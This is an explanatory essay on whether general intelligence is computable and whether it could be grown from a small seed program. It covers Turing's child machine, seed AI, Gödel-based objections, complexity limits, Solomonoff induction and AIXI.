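# Is general intelligence computable, and should it be grown from a small human-designed program?

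## What does it mean to grow a general intelligence from a small seed?

To grow a general intelligence from a seed, designers would write a comparatively small starting program that would then learn most of what it knows. The seed is everything the designers supply before learning begins: the program itself, its goals and any starting knowledge. Designers could instead write in an adult's worth of knowledge and skill by hand, or train a system on an enormous quantity of human writing, as companies do to make language models.

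Human development is the main support for the idea of growing a general intelligence from a small seed. A newborn knows nothing of law, cookery or calculus, and its genes hold a limited amount of information, yet it may grow into an adult who knows all three. If thinking is computable, and nature can produce an adult mind from so small a start, then perhaps engineers could do the same with a fairly short program. This argument has several steps, and someone who accepts one may well reject the next.

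### Algorithms, Turing machines and the computable

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote. Logicians also speak of an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: its instructions are exact and finite in number; following them without error produces the result in a finite number of steps; a person could carry them out with paper and pencil; and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

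In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each rule in its program specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

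A very short program can behave correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of a machine that adds. Each number is written as a row of 1s, with one extra 1 so that zero is visible. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with 1111 and 11111 on its tape, separated by a 0. It erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, which leaves nine 1s in an unbroken row. It then returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and halts on a row of eight, which represents 7. The program has only six rules and can add any two whole numbers, however large, but it will never do anything except add.

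A problem is computable when some Turing machine solves it, given enough time and memory. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent definition. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Turing thought the thesis could not be proved mathematically, because every argument for it ultimately rests on intuition. The evidence for it is still strong, because several very different attempts to define an effective method precisely picked out the same set of functions. Some well-defined problems are not computable. For example, Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol.

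The Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a person can calculate by rote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that what a machine can do may differ. Nobody has shown that a brain works like a clerk following fixed rules, so the thesis alone does not establish that intelligence is computable. The definition of "computable" also sets no limit on time or memory, and some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A computation is tractable only if it fits within the time and memory available in practice.

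Turing's 1936 paper also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then behaves as that machine would. The universal machine's own rules stay fixed, but the program it runs is stored as symbols on the tape, which it can read and overwrite. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, so a program can write other programs or alter itself without paradox.

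### What counts as general intelligence

Whether intelligence is computable, or could grow from something small, depends partly on what the word covers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sum runs over computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes ten extra bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. No algorithm computes K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

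In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to judging a system by its skill alone, because designers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it huge amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. If two programs play a game equally well after equal practice, but one began with a library of expert openings and the other with only the rules, the second is more intelligent by this definition.

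A simpler test, also widely used, counts a system as generally intelligent if it does most of the mental work that people do about as well as they do it, regardless of how it gained that ability. A mind that programmers wrote entirely by hand would pass as readily as one that learned everything. Starting from a small seed therefore doesn't count in a system's favor, whereas on Chollet's definition it is close to a merit in itself. A machine could pass the simpler test even if something in the human brain were uncomputable, provided that its work was as good.

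In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything (in principle)", which is the sense closest to the seed idea. Voss adds that such breadth comes at the expense of specialized skill, since Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

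### Turing's child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains the classic statement of the seed idea. It also introduces the imitation game, a test of whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person by their answers to questions. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game satisfactorily, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He expected the hardware to be adequate and thought the difficulty would be writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace for fifty years would produce roughly a billion digits, but only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

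Turing's quicker method was based on how an adult mind develops, from an initial state at birth through education and other experience. He suggested that programmers write only the initial state, a "child machine", and that teachers supply the rest. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall estimated in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that bringing up the child machine would take part of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the labour of programming the adult mind directly.

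Hall also gives an argument that doesn't rely on any estimate. An adult human can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so anyone who wrote an adult mind by hand would have to write a learner anyway. They might as well write the learner first and let it learn everything else. This is a good reason to write the learner first, but a weaker reason to expect the seed to be small, because the learner might turn out to be most of the program.

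Turing expected that finding a good child machine would take more than one attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it.

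Turing considered teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. A designer can build the machine so that it becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. But if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would receive a great many blows. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language as well. He had already used rewards and punishments to teach one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

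Turing left open how much the designers should build into the child machine. They might make it as simple as they could, or they might give it a complete system of logical inference, with a store of definitions and propositions. He called it a "hope" that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily.

### Fixed learners and self-rewriting programs

Five years later John McCarthy and colleagues wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI as a field. One of the seven aspects of the problem they listed was self-improvement. In the passage Hall quotes, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably "carry out activities which may best be described as self-improvement". They did not specify there whether the machine would improve its knowledge or the machinery by which it gains knowledge.

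People now use the word "seed" in two senses. Some mean a program whose learning code stays as its designers wrote it, so that only its store of knowledge grows. Turing's notebook illustrates this, and the Reykjavik researcher Kristinn Thórisson likewise uses "seed" for the small body of knowledge from which a system starts learning. Others mean a program that rewrites its own mechanisms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for this, and the discussion site LessWrong defines it as a general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Katja Grace, 2014), which summarizes part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a seed AI as a modest system that becomes impressive by improving its own architecture.

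Self-rewriting is attractive because gains might compound. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could also design better machines. Hall points out that this adds a great deal to the original proposal. If people can build a machine equal to themselves, that machine could build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either the people or the machine could go on improving without limit. A learner that reached an adult's abilities would fulfil Turing's plan even if it never changed its learning code.

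The two kinds of seed are hard to separate in practice, and Turing's own design is a borderline case. He acknowledged that a machine whose rules change sounds like a paradox. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules and leaves the underlying ones fixed, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. But he also wanted the child machine to have rules about which reasoning step to try next, such as preferring a method that had proved quicker, and he expected it to work out some of these rules itself. Such rules would change how the machine reasons, and presumably how well it learns, without changing the bottom layer. Calling a system "self-improving" is therefore not very informative without knowing which of its parts can change.

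Yudkowsky and Turing differ more sharply over the size of the seed. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that an AI would probably begin in a primitive state, but that this does not imply a simple architecture. Yudkowsky expected the AI to start with a set of undeveloped subsystems that designers had already fitted to work together, and he blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. He compared lacking a subsystem to lacking a heart, which stops a person from functioning altogether rather than making them less efficient. A seed of this kind could be feeble by human standards and still need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity". It is therefore consistent to believe that general intelligence could grow from a seed while doubting that the seed could be small.

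### Four claims

The case for growing a general intelligence from a small human-designed program rests on four claims:

1. General intelligence is computable.
2. A small start can grow into vast knowledge, as it does in people.
3. Engineers can find such a start and write it as a program.
4. Growing a system this way is better than the alternatives.

If general intelligence were not computable, no program could grow into it, even though children do. But computability does little to support the other claims. The billion digits that Turing's sixty programmers would have typed would also be a computable mind, if they worked, but they would not be a small seed. A process can be computable even if no short program leads to it, or if a short program does but would take longer to run than anyone could wait.

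Human intelligence grows from a small seed, but it is hard to say what counts as part of the seed. A child inherits a genome of limited size, but also receives a body, a language and years of instruction from adults who pass on what earlier generations learned. Turing's child machine also has a teacher to supply knowledge it doesn't start with. The more knowledge comes from outside the seed, the less we can infer from the seed's size about how much engineers would have to provide in total.

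Even with proof that a suitable small program exists, we would still have to find it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of one thousand bits, more than 10³⁰⁰, so even a very short program can be hopeless to find by trial and error. Evolution did find the human starting point, after a very long search. In Grace's summary, Bostrom's quick calculation was that repeating a similar search on computers would take too much computing power to be practical for about a century, although a more efficient version might be possible. Turing would reply that experimenters, unlike evolution, can choose their mutations. How much that helps depends on how well they understand why one design learns better than another.

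Whether the seed route is better depends on the alternatives and on what one wants from the result. In 1950 the alternative was three thousand person-years of programming. Today the alternatives include language models trained on a large part of what people have written, but their training code is also short, which complicates the comparison. Besides the work required, one may care how well people understand the result. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able, to some extent, to predict how the pupil would behave.

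## Is general intelligence a computable process?

General intelligence is computable if a Turing machine with enough time and memory could respond to situations as well as a generally intelligent person does. The machine need not respond perfectly. AIXI, the theoretical agent that would score highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, is not computable, but no person performs at that level.

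The claim that general intelligence is computable concerns only its inputs and outputs. People often confuse it with the claim that a computation would understand or be conscious, or with the claim that the brain is a computer. Many objections to computability are objections to one of those other claims.

### Computing, understanding and being a computer

The best-known argument about understanding is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room, uses a rule book to match Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, and passes out replies that a native speaker would accept. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. But he assumes that the rule book works, so he grants that a procedure can produce the replies. Someone could accept his conclusion and still expect a program to do every job that people do.

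In some activities, a simulation is also the real thing. Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. Similarly, a proof produced by a simulated mathematician is a real proof, even though a simulated storm produces no real rain.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, use the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine, to question whether the brain is a computer. An engineer can model the governor mathematically and run the model on a computer, but most people would still say that the governor itself calculates nothing and just moves as its construction dictates. The brain may likewise be something a computer can model without being a computer itself. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, prefers a much broader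 definition of computation that includes analog and mechanical processes in the body, but holds that all these kinds of computation have the same power in principle and differ in which problems they make easy. On either view, a digital computer might match what a brain does.

### The argument from simulation

The main argument for computability is that the brain is a physical object, and a computer can simulate physical processes as precisely as the purpose requires. A computer could therefore simulate a brain closely enough to respond as well as the brain does. Since some brains are generally intelligent, a computer could be generally intelligent too.

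Such a program would run in small time steps. At each step, it would take a description of every relevant part of the brain, add the signals arriving from the senses, use physical laws to calculate the brain's state a moment later, and output the signals going to the muscles. Its programmers would have to know how the parts behave and how they are connected, but not how the brain thinks.

The premise about physics goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only what a person can calculate by rote. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, which says that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but a Turing machine can compute everything that a quantum computer can, though perhaps far more slowly. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*,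 correctly objects that Turing was analyzing human calculation, not physics, so his work gives no reason to think that every natural process is computable. The physical version therefore needs its own evidence.

The evidence that general intelligence is computable is good but not conclusive. Physicists have proved that some questions about physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. But according to Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, every such proof concerns a model that contains something infinite, such as unlimited precision, and nobody has shown that such infinities exist in nature. They treat both the existence of uncomputable processes in nature and the Church–Turing thesis as conjectures.

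The argument from simulation also does not require perfect accuracy. Writing down a neuron's voltage exactly might take infinitely many digits, but random molecular motion constantly disturbs it, so a brain that relied on the hundredth digit could not work reliably. Randomness is not a serious obstacle either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands consider radioactive decay a likely example of an uncomputable process, because no algorithm predicts when a given atom will decay, but a simulation could still draw random numbers with the right odds. The simulated person would then make some choices that the original did not, but would be just as intelligent.

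An experiment they describe is a harder case for simulation. Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design robot controllers directly in hardware, on a chip with configurable transistors. The controllers worked, but they relied on electrical peculiarities of the patch of chip where they evolved. They performed much worse on another chip, or even elsewhere on the same one, and algorithms the researchers derived from the circuits failed to reproduce the behavior. Brains could depend on their material in the same way. If so, a simulation might have to include very fine detail, which would take a lot of computation. But a process can be hard to summarize and still be computable, and nobody has shown that the chip did anything that a full simulation of its physics would miss.

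Rapaport reasons that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. Turing proved that the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, is not computable, but no comparable proof about cognition has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI should not match human intelligence, though this does not show that it will.

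Observation alone could never show that general intelligence is uncomputable, because some computable function fits any finite record of what people have said and done. But physics might supply indirect evidence. If physicists established that some process is uncomputable, and neuroscientists then found that neurons use it, most people would reconsider whether intelligence is computable. Rapaport sets physical limits aside, so the absence of a mathematical disproof leaves open the possibility that neurons use such a process.

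### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The most famous attempt to prove mathematically that general intelligence is not computable starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in S". If S is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true.

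The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a fixed stock of assumptions and operations, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can never produce the Gödel sentence of S.
3. A human being can see that this sentence is true.
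4. So the human mind is not that machine, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, so Lucas can repeat his argument. He needed to find only one thing that a mind can do and the machine cannot, not to show that minds are better than machines in general. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, notes that the argument, if it worked, would refute even the modest claim that a machine could match the mind's results in arithmetic by a quite different method.

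The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. A person can see directly only that the sentence is true if S is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that S is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing this of some simple, familiar systems, but S here is supposed to capture everything a human mathematician can prove, so they would have to establish their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this point with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared.

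The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes several of Lucas's answers. One is that we can sometimes prove a system consistent by reasoning from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory. But the outside reasoning must itself be consistent, and it isn't clear how people could reason from outside their own minds. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but even if we do, the assumption could be false.

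Other critics say that people are inconsistent. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes that we drop when we notice them. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people don't. Yet a contradiction might lie too deep in someone's beliefs to affect what they say. A machine can also make mistakes and withdraw them. A program that guesses, checks and corrects itself does not present every output as a theorem, and Gödel's work does not rule out such a program reasoning about arithmetic as well as a fallible mathematician does.

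Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that even if a person is a consistent machine, the program may be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. The designers of a system grown from a seed would know the short program it started from. If they also recorded everything it was taught, they could in principle describe the formal system that matches its output and construct its Gödel sentence. They would still not know whether the grown system was consistent, so they could not say that the sentence was true.

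Lucas's mathematician is also an idealization, someone who never dies and can follow a proof of any length. Real people produce only a finite amount in their lives, and the philosopher David Boyer pointed out that a machine could be programmed to produce the same output. Lucas objected that everything a living person could do matters, not just what the person happens to do. But even those possibilities are finite within a limited time. For example, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible typed conversations of up to 20,000 characters on a keyboard with 100 symbols. A table with a sensible reply for each would be finite, so a Turing machine could look up the answers. Nobody could build the table, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. It would also be the opposite of a seed, because someone would have to supply every reply in advance.

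People have the same kind of blind spot as the machine. C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert this sentence, but that does not show that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of the later version. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all their reasoning. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound too. So must a larger system F′, which adds to F the statement that the mathematician is F. The mathematician can therefore tell that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, although it was supposed to contain everything the mathematician could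 work out on that supposition. Penrose concluded that the supposition is false. His argument depends on mathematicians knowing that their own reasoning is sound, which is at least as hard to establish as consistency.

Most mathematical logicians reject both versions. Krajewski describes two main lines of criticism, one holding that we may be consistent machines without being able to know it, and the other that we may be inconsistent machines. The disagreement between these critics does not save Lucas's argument, because we must be either consistent or inconsistent, and the argument fails in both cases. Krajewski also argues that every argument of this type is circular or leads to a contradiction, whatever we assume about human consistency.

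Lucas later counted Gödel among those who had put the argument forward, citing a lecture Gödel gave in 1951. But Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. In a summary he gave the logician Hao Wang in 1972, he said that nothing proved so far ruled out a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover one by experience. They could not prove that it was equal, or that it yielded only correct theorems. The theorem therefore limits what people could prove about a mathematician grown from a seed program, but not what it could do.

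Penrose went on to suggest that consciousness depends on quantum processes that physics does not yet explain. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, dismisses the argument from Gödel as fallacious but stresses that this proposal is separate from it. If brains did use uncomputable physics, the argument from simulation would fail. Engineers might still be able to build a general intelligence, and *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* proposes doing so with uncomputable physics. But the result would not be a program, and growing it would be a different project from Turing's.

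### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject computability on other grounds in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to Rapaport's (2023) reconstruction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave, and they hold that no mathematics can supply one because the brain is a complex system.

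A complex system, in the technical sense used here, is one whose behavior can't be averaged over time or space without losing important information, and whose next state depends on much more than the last step or two. Machine learning needs training data that represents future cases, and Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems never provide it. Human conversation is one of their main examples of such a system. They add that even an approximate model is bound to fail, because its results will diverge from reality exponentially fast.

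Rapaport first replies that "cannot" may mean either that nobody now knows how to model a complex system or that no method could ever exist. To establish the stronger claim, Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof like Turing's for the halting problem, which assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. They cite that proof as a model of mathematical impossibility but offer nothing comparable. Instead they survey known methods and appeal to the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no mathematical revolution will provide a method that works. Even Thurner and colleagues, the specialists whose definition of a complex system Landgrebe and Smith use, describe such systems as algorithmic.

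Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be so good. People misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies, but are still generally intelligent. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. People don't have a complete model of the world either. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that all models leave things out, and that thinking must too, because anyone who attended to everything couldn't act. If an incomplete model of a complex world is enough for a person, it might be enough for a machine.

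This also greatly weakens the point about exponential error. A weather model stops matching the actual weather after a couple of weeks, but the weather it simulates is still realistic. A simulated brain would likewise soon say things that the original person would not have said, but what it said could still make sense. Engineers who want a general intelligence need it to make sense, but they don't need it to predict what a particular person would say.

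They may not need to model a brain at all. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that only a ladder could reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith also held that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport replied in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Later models have strengthened his reply. The remaining part of their case gives good reason to doubt that anyone could predict exactly how a mind, natural or artificial, will behave.

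### What an engine block is for

A third objection comes from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals. An engine block, for example, can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody could list all the uses of such an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. Knowing that the block makes a good paperweight is not enough to infer that it can crack coconuts.

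Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only deduce. Its programmers give it a stock of objects, properties and operations, which it can combine in any number of ways, like Lego bricks, but it can't find a property that was not already implicit in the stock. A person could also cut the bricks or tape them together. A planning program can therefore deduce that an engine block opens coconuts only if it already has the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that such corners break breakable things. Animals such as New Caledonian crows improvise solutions that take several steps without this preparation. Roli and colleagues conclude that not everything organisms do is Turing-computable, and that "true" general intelligence is out of reach for algorithms.

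The weak step in the argument is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". Turing's adding machine contains no list of sums, yet its six rules produce the right answer for numbers that nobody has written down. A program doesn't need to store a list of uses either. If it represents shapes, weights and forces, it can work out what would happen when a coconut hits the corner of an engine block, even if no programmer thought of coconuts. Its basic vocabulary would be fixed, but people can write new books with the same twenty-six letters, and human senses and nerve signals also come in a limited number of types.

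Roli and colleagues argue that the categories a neural network learns are implicit from the start, even if nobody specified them, because the designers fix the training set-up and the measure of success. But a child's concepts are implicit in its genes and upbringing in the same sense, and it is hard to see why this should limit the network and not the child. They also cite mathematical discovery as an example of insight that is not algorithmic, but in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

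The argument about uses rests on another argument, about where goals come from. An organism constantly builds and repairs its own body, so things can be good or bad for it, which makes some features of the world relevant to it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, arguing that a creature must turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can apply any rules, and that this first step is not computational. In their view, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, and its goals come from outside. Roli and colleagues add that nothing a program does comes from the history of its own internal organization.

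One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, answers that a language model has plenty of such history, in the weights it acquired during training and in the text of the conversation so far. This answers the claim about history but not the claim about having a stake. Still, where a goal came from doesn't determine how well a system pursues it. People didn't choose the hunger and curiosity that evolution gave them, and a seed by definition includes the goals that its designers supply. An algorithm may not count as a general intelligence if that requires having concerns of its own, but this objection doesn't apply if the test is simply whether a system can do most of the mental work that people do.

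The argument from simulation is a further difficulty for the biologists. Crows are physical, so if a computer simulated a crow and its surroundings in enough detail, the simulated crow would find the same tools as a real one. To reject this conclusion, the biologists have to say that something in a living body can't be fully simulated. Jaeger does cite arguments, based on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's work, that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. But Jaeger also calls it trivially true that computers can approximate physical processes, and grants that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. Jaeger's main complaint is that such a system would mimic agency without having it. Roli and colleagues concede that observers might be unable to tell an algorithm that mimics agency from a real agent, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. Such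 an algorithm would be enough to settle this dispute, because it would have computed the behavior.

In Roli and colleagues' most telling example, a robot has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. Moving at random, it may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it cannot determine that this will be useful and that moving the block to the left will not. Opening the coconut may take several such discoveries in combination, and the robot gets no sign of progress until the nut breaks. They call success under these conditions blind luck "over some unknown time scale". Yet a program that tried every sequence of movements in a simulated workshop, shortest first, would be certain to find one that opens the coconut, if any does. The robot's problem is therefore computable, but the example shows that the search could take a very long time.

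## If it is computable, is it practical to compute?

A problem can be computable and still take longer to solve than anyone could wait. Suppose the robot with the engine block can make ten different movements at each step, and a program tests a billion sequences of movements per second in its simulated workshop. The time it needs depends on how many movements it takes to open the coconut:

| Movements needed | Sequences to try | Time required |
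|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁵ | a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |

The universe is only about 14 billion years old. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a thousand times as fast could manage only three more movements in the same time. This is exponential growth, in which each addition to the problem multiplies the work. If the work instead grew with the cube of the number of movements, going from 15 movements to 30 would multiply it by 8 rather than by 10¹⁵. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

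The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018), argues that efficiency matters to philosophers as well as engineers. For example, looking up every reply in a table is a computable way of talking, but the table would have to be impractically large, which is the main reason to be sure that nobody talks that way.

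### Running a mind and finding one

If thinking is a computation, brains are good evidence that running a general intelligence is tractable. A person has one body and a few decades, and usually answers a question within seconds. Many cognitive scientists therefore accept what *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis, which holds that people have only the mental capacities they can exercise in a realistic time with the resources they have. A digital computer might still need many more steps than a brain to do the same work.

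The computation needed to find the right program is separate from the computation needed to run it. The robot's search is slow because there are so many candidates, even though each takes only a moment to test. A seed has the same problem if it must search for most of what it will know. It may take far too long to grow, even if the mature program needs little computation to run.

### An ideal learner that nobody can run

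In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described how a machine with no knowledge of the world could learn to predict any sequence that a computable process generates. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, explains the idea by imagining that someone tosses a coin to choose each bit of a computer program. The probability that the program's output begins with the string x is

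P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is its length in bits. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit, the machine compares P for x followed by 0 with P for x followed by 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. One program that fits it prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 five times and then only 1s. If the first program is 20 bits long and the second is 30, the first has 1,024 times the weight, so the machine gives 0 a much higher probability than 1. The sum includes every computable pattern, so nobody has to specify which kinds to look for.

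The method needs very little data. Özkural gives a limit on its expected total squared error, where the error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability and the true one. However long the sequence, the limit is about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that generates it. If that program is 400 bits long, the limit is about 139, so on average the method could give a 50% chance to an outcome that was certain no more than about 550 times.

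Solomonoff's method takes only a few lines to state, but no computer can carry it out exactly. To calculate P(x), a computer would have to determine which programs eventually output x, which is as uncomputable as the halting problem. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add the weight of each one that produces x. Its estimate will rise towards the true value, but there is no way to compute how far below that value it still is.

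Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, acts at each step and then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If its life ends at step m, the action it takes at step t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−|q|)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the agent's environment. Given the agent's actions, it outputs exactly the percepts received so far, followed by one particular future. The last sum therefore gives each future its Solomonoff weight. The square brackets add up the rewards in that future. Each Σ(e) covers every percept that might arrive at a step, and each max(a) assumes that AIXI will then choose the best action available. The "arg max" selects the action that begins the best plan.

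AIXI's weights are as uncomputable as Solomonoff's, and planning would be infeasible even if the weights were known. With ten actions and ten percepts possible at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 10²⁰ futures.

In theory, AIXI is an extremely small seed: one line of mathematics, with no knowledge of the world, that would learn whatever its environment could teach it. But it can be so short only because nobody could run it as a program. Legg proved that powerful computable predictors have to be complex. AIXI is also less neutral than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that the right choice of machine can make any agent optimal on Legg and Hutter's measure. Hutter and Jan Leike themselves wrote in 2015 that such results undermine the earlier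 claims that AIXI is optimal.

### What a computable version costs

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per decision. Before it starts, it searches for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. For each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action proposed by the one that predicts the most reward. AIXItl does at least as well as the best agent that can be proved good within the same limits, but each decision takes about t · 2^l steps. If l is 1,000, the length in bits of a 125-character line of text, AIXItl may have to run about 10³⁰¹ programs for every decision.

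Levin search, which searches for a program to solve a given problem, requires a similar amount of computation. It gives short programs more running time than long ones, and doubles the time limit until a program solves the problem. Özkural calculates that finding a 400-bit program this way would take about 2⁴⁰⁰ (roughly 10¹²⁰) times as long as running it.

Solomonoff's remedy was to let the machine reuse what it had already found. If a 400-bit solution shares 300 bits with an earlier one, the machine has only 100 bits left to find, and in the best case the search is 2³⁰⁰ times faster. Özkural tested this on six simple problems that each required a program to work out a function from examples. Reuse cut the time to solve all six from 7,150 seconds to 245. The program computed x⁴ by squaring a square, and reuse made the search for that solution 272 times faster.

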